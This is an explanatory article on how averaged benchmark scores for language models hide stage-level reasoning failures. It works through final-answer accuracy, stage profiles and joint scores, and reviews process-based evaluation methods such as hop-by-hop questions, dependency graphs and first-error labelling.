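# How average benchmark scores hide early reasoning failures in language models, and what stage-by-stage scoring shows

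## What does a benchmark score add up?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Developers test a new model on it and publish the score, usually as a percentage, which readers use to compare the model with others. Benchmarks cover school mathematics, exam questions, programming, scientific work and, more recently, whole office projects. Many of the problems take several stages, but the published score is usually a single average. That average shows how often a model succeeds, but not where its work goes wrong when it fails, so some evaluators mark the stages separately. Critics of averages often also argue that models tend to fail early, and that better scoring would change which model looks best. Judging either claim requires knowing what the average includes.

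### One problem, from prompt to leaderboard

Suppose a 200-litre tank already contains 40 litres, a tap adds 12 litres a minute, and a leak drains 4 litres a minute. To find how many minutes the tank takes to fill, the solver has to set up the equation 40 + (12 − 4)t = 200, derive an expression for the unknown, t = (200 − 40)/(12 − 4), and calculate 160/8 = 20.

In a benchmark, this problem would be one *item*. The evaluator sends it to the model as a prompt, the model writes out some reasoning and an answer, and a program finds the answer in the text. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a simple method for GSM8K, a collection of similar grade-school word problems. A search pattern picks out the last number the model wrote, and the item counts as correct only if that number exactly matches the reference answer. The scorer in *Can Computation from Earlier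 Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) instead reads the last answer the model put in a box, accepts equivalent forms such as a fraction for a decimal, and counts an answer it cannot find as wrong. Under either method, the tank problem gets a single mark, 1 for "20" and 0 for anything else, which does not record whether the equation and the algebra were correct.

The leaderboard figure is the mean of these marks, which is (x₁ + … + x_N)/N for N items with marks x₁ to x_N. This is *final-answer accuracy*, the share of items whose last answer is correct, however the model reached it. Some evaluators give the model each item several times and average all the attempts together. Artificial Analysis does this for several of the tests behind its public rankings, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

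Even a simple accuracy score depends on which items are included in the total. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, scored the same predictions two ways, dividing the number of correct answers first by all items and then only by items with a valid answer. A model with 72 correct answers and 10 unreadable ones out of 100 scores 72% by the first method and 80% by the second.

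### Four scores from the same work

A *stage* is a part of a task with its own test of success. The three stages of the tank problem are set up, derive and calculate. A *step* is a single written move in the model's reasoning. A stage may contain many steps, and a model might write six lines for the calculation alone.

Suppose an evaluator marks every stage of four such problems, and passes a stage if it follows properly from whatever the model wrote before it. One model's results might look like this:

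| Problem | Set up | Derive | Calculate | Last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | right |
| B | fail | pass | pass | wrong |
| C | pass | pass | fail | wrong |
| D | fail | fail | pass | right |

Problem B is the tank problem. The model adds the leak rate to the tap rate instead of subtracting it, writes 40 + 16t = 200, makes no other mistakes and gets the wrong answer, 10 minutes. Problem D is similar, and the model makes the same mistake, but it then miscopies a number while rearranging the equation. The two errors happen to cancel, so its final answer is correct.

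Final-answer accuracy is 50%, since A and D end in the right number. The *stage profile*, which lists each stage's score separately, is 50% for setting up, 75% for deriving and 75% for calculating. The mean of those three, the *average stage score*, is 67%. The *joint score*, the share of items on which the model gets every stage right in the same attempt, is 25%, because only A is sound throughout. All four measures are calculated correctly from the same work, but only the profile shows that this model has the most trouble setting problems up.

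*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of research programming, shows how far apart these numbers can be in practice. It splits 80 problems from working scientists into 338 subproblems, each with its own tests. The share of subproblems solved is an average stage score in which problems with more parts count for more, and the share of main problems solved is a joint score. In 2024 the best-scoring model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.0% of the subproblems and 4.6% of the main problems.

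Models have improved greatly since then, and defects in the test caused some of the earlier failures. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked the test problems by hand and found 192 defects that made the grader reject correct solutions. With expert-written background supplied, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.2% on subproblems and 23.4% on main problems in the original test, and 98.3% and 92.2% in the repaired one. The gap between subproblem and main-problem scores narrows as scores approach 100%, but widens again in harder settings. Without the background text, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the repaired subproblems but 65.6% of the main problems.

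A reader who looks up a SciCode result may see only the higher of the two scores, subproblem accuracy. The research group Epoch AI charts this score because it is the only one the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for SciCode reports. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of problems solved.

Stage profiles are also used outside programming. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) scores engineering solutions by models that read both images and text. It gives 0 to 10 for each of several stages, including characterizing the problem, choosing equations, doing the algebra and reaching the final answer, and it also averages those scores. Scores for algebra and the final answer had a correlation of 0.69. Scores for the early conceptual stages had almost no correlation with those for the final calculations, so in this experiment doing well on the final calculations was poor evidence of doing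 well on the early stages.

### Three kinds of averaging

Complaints about "the average" tend to run together three operations that lose different things.

Averaging over items is the least harmful kind of averaging. It combines the tank, a train timetable and a wage calculation into one percentage, and discards which of them the model got right. Little is lost if the items are a fair sample of one kind of problem, but if they fall into groups of unequal size, the largest group dominates the score. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of life-science research tasks, avoids this in its analysis tasks by averaging within each family of analyses before averaging across families.

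The headline numbers in general rankings are averages over unrelated tasks. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Sebastian Raschka, who tracks these figures in a gallery of models, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. According to Artificial Analysis, some tests are pass or fail, one measures the share of objectives completed but gives zero if the model breaks a guardrail, one gives credit only when a response meets every criterion, and one is a rescaled rating from head-to-head comparisons. Because the tests are scored in different ways, 26.0 is not a percentage of any one thing. But no work passes between the tests, so a model's failure on a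 coding test does not affect its answers on a science test.

Averaging over stages of the same task is different because the stages depend on one another. A model that calculates flawlessly from the wrong equation gets the wrong filling time, yet an average stage score still awards it two marks out of three. The criticism that averages hide early failures applies to this kind of averaging, and also to final-answer accuracy, which doesn't mark the stages at all. Blending coding with science in a general index may be objectionable for other reasons, but it doesn't support this criticism.

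The overall DISCERN score uses all three operations. It starts from single tasks, combines three levels of research work (preparing data, verifying analyses and forming hypotheses) by a rule that penalizes a weak level more than an ordinary mean would, and then averages over eight scientific tracks. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 75.8 overall and Claude Opus 5 scores 75.6, but they differ more on the separate levels. Sol scores 80.1 on preparing data, 78.9 on verifying analyses and 70.0 on forming hypotheses, while Opus scores 85.3, 81.7 and 63.0. Based on these scores, a laboratory would choose Opus to check its data but Sol to form new hypotheses.

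### Independent stages and inherited work

Staged benchmarks also differ in what the model has in front of it when a later stage begins.

DISCERN uses separate tasks for its three levels, with 79 at the first, 102 at the second and 22 at the third. At the hypothesis level, a model receives a dossier that Huang and colleagues built from reference analyses, regardless of what the model did with the data earlier. In the tank example, this would mean giving every model the correct equation and asking only for the algebra. A prepared, correct starting state of this kind is a *checkpoint*. It makes the source of a failure easy to identify, since a failure at the algebra cannot come from a bad set-up. However, no attempt runs through all three levels, so DISCERN can yield a profile but no joint score.

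The alternative is an *end-to-end run*, in which the model builds on its own earlier work, so a model that wrote 16t has to continue from 16t. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents (models that edit files and run programs on their own) extend one software feature through two to ten successive requests. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent doesn't see the results, and nobody repairs a failed stage before the next request. After the last request, another set of hidden tests checks the complete feature. This final check is close to a joint score but not identical, because an agent that fails the second stage and fixes the fault during the fourth can still pass it. Scores for later stages are also harder to interpret, because a failure there may be an *inherited error*, caused by a mistake at an earlier stage.

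Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's description which kind it is. AA-Briefcase, one of the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, simulates business projects that last several weeks, with two to five linked tasks a week. But models complete each task in an independent run, and for later weeks they may receive standard files in place of their own earlier submissions. The questions in *MSCoRe* (Lei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) span industrial chains from design to recycling, but each answer gets one score for its overlap in wording with a reference text, rather than separate scores for each stage.

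Splitting a task into stages does not guarantee that the stages depend on each other. Wang and colleagues report that before building FeatureArc, they tried splitting single feature requests into stages, but the parts behaved largely as independent tasks. They then used the histories of real software projects, where developers had extended the same feature several times.

SciCode evaluators may give the model reference solutions to the earlier subproblems or make it continue from its own. Tian and colleagues consider the second setting more realistic, and harder because errors accumulate. In the protocol that Hu and colleagues describe, solutions to later subproblems may call the reference functions for earlier ones. A high main-problem score under that rule is good evidence that the model can do every part, but weaker evidence that it could solve the whole problem by building on its own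 earlier solutions.

### How one number became normal, and why the process came back

Final-answer scoring became standard because it was inexpensive, automatic and easy to compare. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the 8,500 problems of GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, even the largest models did poorly on them, so counting right answers separated strong systems from weak ones. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) puts final answers inside a box command so that a program can find and compare them even when the model writes out a full solution. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, requires only a letter as the answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, class all three as final-output evaluation. They say the approach scales easily but doesn't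 explain how the model obtained its answer, which may be right for the wrong reason or wrong after an almost correct chain of reasoning.

That weakness mattered less when models failed often. By the time of the survey, GPT-5.4 had scored 98.1% on GSM8K and 94.0% on MMLU, and newer models have followed. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the first and fifth best models on each of 60 benchmarks with the statistical noise expected in their scores. They found high or very high saturation on 29, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separate the leading models. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) used a cruder threshold and found that models had already passed 80% accuracy on 27 of 52 benchmarks reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They called for measures that capture intermediate reasoning steps.

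When leading models become too hard to tell apart, the usual remedy is a harder test. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index for this reason in version 4.0, since replaced by version 5, and top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. The written solutions behind the old scores may still be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) kept only correct solutions to items that the best earlier models had all solved, so accuracy could not distinguish the models. It then used an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other models' output, to compare the solutions in pairs. The resulting predictions of how well each model would do on harder items had about 5.3 times less error than a baseline that used scores alone. The method is not yet dependable, because in mathematics and science it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten periods tested.

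Agents gave evaluators the other reason to look at the process. When a task runs for hours and ends in "fail", developers learn very little from the result. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) says that "outcome-only scoring hides the path" and that one score cannot show where a wrong answer began. Zhang and colleagues describe evaluation moving from scoring final answers to judging reasoning steps and then, for agents, to checking whether files, accounts and programs ended up in the state the user wanted. Both newer methods lose some of the ease that made a single score attractive. Judging the steps often means relying on an LLM, and checking the end state requires a working environment that evaluators can reset and replay.

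## How can an average hide an early failure?

The average stage score weights every stage equally and ignores which problems the failures occur in. It therefore stays the same if the failures move from the last stage to the first, or if they are concentrated in a few problems instead of spread over many. Other formulas, such as geometric means and gates, penalize a weak stage.

### Three models with the same average

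Suppose three models each attempt 100 problems like the tank, and an evaluator marks the three stages by the same rule as before.

Model A passes each stage on 90 problems and fails all three stages on the same 10. Model B also passes each stage on 90 problems, but it fails a different 10 at each stage, so 30 of its solutions contain an error. Model C sets up only 70 problems correctly, but it derives and calculates without a mistake on all 100, including the 30 where it started from a wrong equation.

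| Model | Set up | Derive | Calculate | Average stage score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| C | 70% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% |

All three models average 90%, but A gets 90 problems right from start to finish, while B and C each get only 70. If no errors happen to cancel out, these joint scores are also the final-answer accuracies, so A gives the wrong filling time in one problem out of ten, and B and C in three out of ten.

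B and C have the same joint score because it measures only whether a solution contains a failure, not where the failure occurs. The stage profile differs between B and C, but it is identical for A and B. Evaluators need to report both measures to distinguish all three models.

The difference matters to a developer deciding what to fix. Suppose training could perfect one stage without changing the others. Perfecting C's set-up would raise its joint score from 70% to 100%, while perfecting any one of B's stages would raise its joint score only to 80%. Perfecting any one of A's stages would not change its joint score, because the same 10 problems would still fail at the other two stages.

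Neither the average nor the joint score depends on the order of the stages. A fourth model that scored 100%, 100% and 70% would match C on both, but all its passes in the first two stages would be sound work on the right equation. C set up three in ten problems wrongly and still averaged 90%, because it passed both later stages on those problems. Those passes make up 60 of its 270.

### The limits on the joint score

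The stage scores do put limits on the joint score. Let p₁ to pₙ be the shares of items that pass each of n stages. An item that passes every stage must pass the hardest one, so the joint score can't exceed the smallest p. For the lower limit, consider the failures. A share 1 − p₁ of the items fails the first stage, 1 − p₂ fails the second, and so on. These failures spoil the most items when no two of them fall on the same item, and then the spoiled share is the sum of all the (1 − p) terms. Subtracting that sum from 1 leaves p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), and since a share can't be negative, the full result is

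max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint score ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. For A and B, the lower limit is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 and the upper limit is 0.9. Model A has a joint score at the upper limit, and B has one at the lower limit. For C, both limits equal 0.7, so its profile alone determines its joint score. The limits are always equal when all the failures occur at one stage.

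If stage failures are independent, meaning that failing one stage doesn't change the chance of failing another, the joint score lies between the limits and equals the product of the stage scores. For A and B, that would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. A joint score above the product, like A's, means that failures tend to fall on the same items, while one below it, like B's, means that they tend to fall on different items.

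The range widens quickly as tasks get longer. If every stage has a pass rate of 90%, the possible joint scores are:

| Number of stages | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |

A model can therefore score high on single steps and still often fail whole tasks. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) breaks exam questions into a chain of sub-questions, gives a model the earlier part of the chain, and asks for the next answer. Accuracy is typically around 80% to 90% at each position. If a model got each step right 85% of the time and failures were independent, it would complete a six-step chain only 38% of the time. Some failures on whole questions may also come from having to work out what to do next, which this test doesn't measure because the evaluator supplies each sub-question.

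### Do real models look more like A or B?

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,440 problems in defeasible reasoning, where new information can overturn a conclusion that seemed justified. In one of the benchmark's twelve tasks, a model reads a set of premises, rules and priorities and decides whether each of several claims is justified, overruled or undecided. A program computes the right answers. The benchmark reports one score that gives partial credit and another that counts only completely correct answers.

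Models can earn high partial credit while getting few problems completely right. On the claims task, Qwen3.5-27B earned 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got only 35.8% of the problems completely right. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned 89.7 and got 34.2% completely right. Even the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, earned 93.6 but got only 57.5% completely right on a task that asks where the support for a claim breaks down. Formatting explains almost none of this gap. Deveci and colleagues sorted 11,671 failed answers from nine of the 18 models, not including Gemini, and found only 6 with the right content in the wrong layout.

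A low rate of complete success might still come only from small, unrelated errors multiplying, as in the 72.9% above. To check, they predicted how often each of these nine models would get a whole problem right if its errors on separate claims were independent. They did this by multiplying the model's accuracies on each kind of claim within the same band of problem levels. Actual success was higher than predicted in 45 of the 47 comparisons where a model solved at least one problem, in one case by a factor of 12.5. In another 13 comparisons the model solved nothing, but the prediction was so close to zero that these cases are weak evidence either way.

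The errors therefore cluster in particular problems, and the result is more like model A than model B. The resemblance is only partial, because model A's joint score equals its average, while Qwen's joint score of 35.8% is far below its average of 88.7%. The experiment also does not show whether errors come early or late, because the claims are parts of a single answer rather than successive stages.

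Errors can bunch in the same problems because those problems are harder, even if no error causes another. For example, a model might pass all three stages on an easy half of the problems and 80% of stages on a hard half, with independent failures within each half. Its average would be 90% and its joint score 75.6%, above the 72.9% expected if failures were independent across the whole set. Deveci and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish harder problems from dependence among the claims. They found that longer derivations lowered accuracy on single claims in 19 of 20 model configurations, so difficulty is probably part of the explanation.

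The repaired SciCode results seem to follow the same pattern. SciCode problems have about four parts each. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% on subproblems, so it would solve about 45% of whole problems if failures were independent. It solved 65.6%. The 45% figure is a rough estimate because the problems vary in length, but the gap is large.

### Steps that nearly every model fails

An average can also hide a weakness that many models share. *V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) contains 702 problems about images, each with a chain of two to six questions leading to a final answer. To decide who caused a road accident, for example, it helps to ask first about the condition of each vehicle. In one version of the test, the model picks the most useful next question, and in the other it answers questions chosen by human experts.

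On the second version, GPT-5 averaged 84.6% on the intermediate questions and o1 averaged 79.5%. Scattered mistakes could easily produce these averages. Fan and colleagues warn that such averages "can mask process-level failures", so they compared six models step by step. They classed a problem as hard if all six models failed the same step, or if the models got fewer than half of its steps right on average. They classed it as easy if no model failed any step. In the answering version, 69 of 375 problems were hard and only 82 were easy. In the question-picking version, 43 of 351 were hard and only 21 were easy.

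The steps that at least five of the six models failed tended to come early in hard problems about deduction, navigation and finding information in an image, but late in hard problems that required guessing from incomplete evidence. Such steps were rare in problems of moderate difficulty.

Part of that contrast follows from the definition of a hard problem, as Fan and colleagues recognize, so the positions are more informative than the contrast. A step that every model fails could also have a wrong answer in the key, as SciCode's defects showed. Fan and colleagues had experts check each chain in two further rounds, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The six models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may get past some of these steps. V-REX is good evidence that models can have a respectable average score and still share a bottleneck, but the bottleneck is not always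 early.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Final-answer accuracy loses information in a different way, because a solution with faulty reasoning gets full credit if its final answer is correct, and a wrong answer gets zero no matter where the reasoning went wrong.

Language models fairly often reach correct answers despite a mistake in the working. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three frontier models. They classed 130 as correct with no error, 24 as correct but containing a false step, and 83 as wrong. By their count, about 16% of the solutions with correct answers contained an error.

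Most of those errors did little damage. In 8 of the 24 solutions, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it before reaching its conclusion. In 7, the error concerned a side claim, and in another 7 it was a numerical or algebraic slip too small to change the answer. The other two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answers. Part of the question for one of these asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity, but the answer was still correct because the added mass lowers the frequency too.

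Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *EngTrace*, looked for the same thing in engineering. They wrote programs that generate a problem and every intermediate value in its solution, and a separate checking program that redoes the arithmetic a model shows. In the current version of the benchmark, which covers eleven recent models, the checking program flagged a wrong calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. Experts reached a decision on 189 of these flags and confirmed 171 as real errors.

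These slips can distinguish models whose final-answer scores are nearly equal. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.7% and 98.8% on final answers, but the program flagged 14.3% of Sonnet's correct answers and only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. The comparison is a little unfair to Sonnet, which showed more calculations per answer and so gave the program more to check. The program also misses many flawed steps. Even with an LLM judge checking the remaining steps, Gull and colleagues found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in correct answers.

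How often a faulty solution ends in the right answer depends partly on the kind of fault. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined older models' solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Among solutions with at least one invalid step, the final answer was correct 52% of the time when every step was still relevant to the problem and followed logically from the ones before, and 24% of the time otherwise. These percentages are imprecise because the sample had only about 50 faulty solutions. In V-REX, the larger models still reached the right final answer between 46% and 63% of the time when they got an intermediate answer wrong. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those right answers were presumably guesses.

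A wrong final answer can also hide correct work. In EngTrace, the wrong answers of the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate values. Chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Do and colleagues found that some wrong solutions were logical until a late mistake, while others went wrong much earlier. Both kinds get a zero for the final answer, and that score doesn't show what repair they need. The survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* points out that different errors need different repairs. A model that started from an unsupported premise may need to look up evidence, one that made a bad inference needs to correct that step, and one that reused an earlier error needs to redo everything that depended on it.

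### The case for averages

Final-answer accuracy is a good measure of how often a model succeeds. For the three models above, it would correctly be 90%, 70% and 70%. Lucky answers do not necessarily distort it much. In the physics study, 65.0% of all answers were correct, and counting the two that had no valid argument behind them as wrong would lower this only to 64.1%. Even Do and colleagues, who want evaluators to examine the reasoning, call final-answer scoring "simple and useful for tracking high-level progress".

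The average score over steps can also be a good guide to overall success. Across the 32 models in V-REX, average accuracy on the intermediate questions correlated at 0.948 with accuracy on the final question when models answered it directly. For picking the right questions, the correlation was 0.858. The models ranged from very small ones to the best of their time, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Two models of similar strength could still rank in the opposite order under a different score.

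Averages are also often more stable than joint scores. Across many different sets of 100 similar problems, model B's average stage score would typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points and its joint score by about 4.6, because a solution with one failed stage still gets two-thirds of the credit in the average but none in the joint score. For model A, which fails all three stages together, both scores would vary by 3 points. Partial credit is especially useful when complete success is rare. On one ArgGYM task, increasing GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort raised its partial score from 10.3 to 24.5, but the joint score alone would have shown no improvement because complete success stayed at zero.

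Final answers are also easier to mark, since marking the working usually takes experts. V-REX needed five PhD-level annotators to write and cross-check its question chains, and Yeadon and colleagues had only enough resources for physicists to annotate 174 of their 237 solutions.

This defence is much stronger for final-answer accuracy than for the average stage score. A model that averages 90% over ten stages could get every stage right on anywhere from 0% to 90% of problems. Even with an accurate success rate, users may not know how far they can rely on a model for a particular kind of problem. In EngTrace, GPT-5.4 mini scored 96.9% on final answers, but when Gull and colleagues gave it 15 versions of each problem with different numbers, it solved all 15 for only 72% of the problems.

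## How do evaluators find the point where reasoning went wrong?

To find where a solution went wrong, an evaluator has to judge the work between the question and the answer. If the evaluator knows the correct answer to every intermediate question, they can ask the model those questions one at a time and check each answer. They can also map which steps of a written solution depend on which, or have people read the solution and label its first wrong step. These methods detect different faults, so a solution that passes one may fail another.

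### Questions with known intermediate answers

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents 967 general-knowledge questions, each with a fixed route to the answer. Each question combines four simple questions, called *hops*, whose answers feed into one another, and at least one hop needs some mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the questions from an older collection of two-hop questions and a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Ten students then spent about 300 hours checking the facts, the calculations and the links between hops, and rejected about 200 of the 1,172 candidates.

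One question asks for a political party in the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. The party dates from a certain number of years before 1968, and that number equals the number of different three-person committees that seven candidates can form. The hops are:

| Hop | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who wrote *Candida*? | Bernard Shaw |
| 2 | What was Shaw's country of citizenship? | Ireland |
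| 3 | How many three-person committees can seven people form? | 35 |
| 4 | Which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968? | Fine Gael |

The model chooses from four parties. Suppose it picks Fianna Fáil, which was founded in 1926, 42 years before 1968. It may have counted 42 committees, or counted 35 and got the party's date wrong. To find out which, the evaluator asks the four questions separately and supplies the correct answers to the earlier hops each time. If the model answers 42 at hop 3, it can't count the committees, but if it answers 35 and still picks Fianna Fáil at hop 4, it has the date wrong.

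Each hop in this version starts from a checkpoint. Gu and colleagues also ran the hops as a chain, in which the model's own answers carry forward, so a model that answers 42 at hop 3 has to look for a party from 1926 at hop 4. This is closer to an end-to-end run, although the evaluator still breaks up the question.

The table gives results for three models that reasoned step by step, with correct earlier answers supplied at each hop:

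| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

The highest score on whole questions was 77.0%, by the older Claude Opus 4.1. All three models in the table did worst at hop 4, even though they started it with correct information, so earlier mistakes can't have caused these failures. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of combining several facts. The last hop also seems harder in itself. In the *Candida* question, hop 1 requires naming the author of a well-known play, while hop 4 requires a subtraction and the founding dates of several parties.

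Inherited errors added fairly little. When models answered without writing out any reasoning and had to build on their own earlier answers, they got hop 4 wrong 33.0% of the time on average. When they were given the correct earlier answers, the error rate was 4.7 points lower, so most of the failures at the last hop would have happened anyway.

A model can also get every hop right and still get the whole question wrong. Gu and colleagues grouped the questions by how many hops a model got wrong when it answered them separately. When it got none wrong, it answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Reasoning step by step raised this by 21.9 points. When it got three hops wrong, reasoning step by step made almost no difference. Writing out the reasoning seems to help a model combine facts it knows, but not to make up for facts it doesn't know.

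If a model answers all four hops correctly when asked separately but still fails the full question, it must have gone wrong in splitting up the question or in carrying an answer forward. Scoring the hops separately tests neither step. The hop scores also show only how a model handles each part when asked about it directly, and it may have handled that part differently when it attempted the full question.

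Some failures happen after the reasoning ends. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write its answer instead of choosing from four options, reasoning step by step lowered its exact-match score from 20.7% to 14.8%. Gu and colleagues read the responses and found that the model often put its answer inside long prose, where the marking program couldn't find it.

The method also needs a single route to the answer. Many mathematics problems have several good solutions, and a model that takes an unexpected one may never produce the intermediate values in the answer key.

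### A graph of what depends on what

Evaluators can start from the model's own solution, so that they don't have to prescribe a route to the answer. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to give three things at each step: a justification, the numbers of the earlier steps it relies on, and a new conclusion. These define a *directed acyclic graph*. Each conclusion is a point, or *node*, and an arrow runs from each premise to the conclusion the model drew from it. "Acyclic" means the arrows never form a loop, so no step depends on itself.

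Their main example asks how many whole numbers k from −300 to 300 leave the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k with exactly one real solution for x. The answer is 300, because log k exists only when k is positive, and each k from 1 to 300 then gives one solution. Here is a solution, adapted from theirs, that gets there after a wrong turn:

| Step | Conclusion | Later steps that use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The equation is 2 log(x − 1) = log k | 4, 5, 6 |
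| 2 | k is a whole number from −300 to 300 | 10 |
| 3 | There must be exactly one solution | 10 |
| 4 | x > 1 | 9 |
| 5 | k > 0 | 10 |
| 6 | (x − 1)² = k | 7 |
| 7 | x = 1 ± √k | 8, 9 |
| 8 | For any k there are two solutions | none |
| 9 | Only x = 1 + √k is a solution | 10 |
| 10 | There are 300 valid values of k | final answer |

Step 8 is false, and the model drops it. In the graph it is a branch that leads nowhere. Zhang and colleagues call a graph *logically closed* if every node except the final answer has at least one arrow leaving it:

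out-degree(v) ≥ 1 for every node v other than the final answer.

Evaluators can tell whether the graph is closed by checking each step separately. If every step before the final answer has an arrow to a later step and there are no loops, following the arrows from any step eventually leads to the final answer. In this solution, step 8 has no outgoing arrows, so the graph isn't closed, though it would be if step 8 were removed.

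The *perfect reasoning rate* is the share of attempts that are logically closed and also end in the right answer. For N attempts at one problem, it is

PRR = (c₁a₁ + … + c_N a_N)/N,

where cᵢ is 1 if the graph of attempt i is closed, aᵢ is 1 if its final answer is correct, and each is 0 otherwise. The score for a whole benchmark is the mean over its problems. Suppose a model attempts the logarithm problem four times and produces two clean solutions, the solution above and a wrong answer. Its final-answer accuracy is 75% and its perfect reasoning rate is 50%.

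The two measures can differ much more. For example, a problem might have two routes of four steps each from the same starting point, one to the right answer and one to a wrong answer. A model that keeps choosing at random which route to extend, until it reaches the end of one, gets the right answer half the time. But its solution is closed and correct only if it chooses the right route every time, which happens in one attempt out of 16. Each extra step in the routes halves that rate again.

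Zhang and colleagues tested five models on problems from three 2025 mathematics competitions, with 32 attempts at each problem. On AIME, an American high-school competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right in 52.4% of attempts and had a perfect reasoning rate of 17.0%. The smaller Flash-Lite scored 37.4% and 15.9%, so Flash led by 15 points in accuracy but only about one point in perfect reasoning. When the models could think before writing their solutions, both measures rose, to 64.0% and 35.9% for Flash and 49.2% and 24.5% for Flash-Lite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that exploring more options raises accuracy, while the ability to reason cleanly differs much less between models.

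But a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning. One AIME problem asks for the area of a seven-sided figure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got it right in 4 of 32 attempts. Zhang and colleagues examined one of these correct solutions and found that no later step used 8 of its 33 steps. Any one of those eight would have been enough to fail the solution. Two of them restate the order of points along a line, which the model relied on later without citing these steps. Four are side remarks. Only the other two reflect a change of plan, in which the model calculated the areas of two triangles for one method and then switched to one that used coordinates.

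Longer solutions have more chances to fail in this way. Flash's correct AIME solutions averaged 30.2 steps, while those that counted as perfect averaged 23.3, partly because easier problems need fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues also report a softer measure that allows a chosen share of unused steps. Under this measure, a dead-end branch of ten steps counts as only one unused step, because each of the first nine leads to the next.

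The graph doesn't show whether a step is true, which is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues assume that every step is correct and leave calculation errors to other tools. In problem D of the tank example, a wrong equation and a copying mistake cancelled out. The solution would still count as perfect reasoning, because each step feeds into the next and the final answer is right. An error-free solution would not count as perfect if it also mentioned that the tank starts one-fifth full but never used that fact. Zhang and colleagues point out that a proof in the proof-checking language Lean has the same graph structure. However, Lean also checks that each step is valid.

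### Labels for the first wrong step

For ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts read 3,400 solutions that language models had written to mathematics problems, and labelled the earliest wrong step in each, if there was one. Evaluators give the model being tested a problem and its solution, and check whether it produces the same label. For a solution with n steps, the label is a number from 1 to n, or −1 if there is no error. For the tank solution that begins with 40 + 16t = 200, the correct label is 1.

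The benchmark score combines two accuracies. Let E be the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and C the share of flawless solutions for which it answers −1. The score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2EC/(E + C).

The harmonic mean is always closer to the lower of the two numbers. A model that answered −1 every time would have C = 100% and E = 0%, which gives an ordinary mean of 50% but an F1 of zero.

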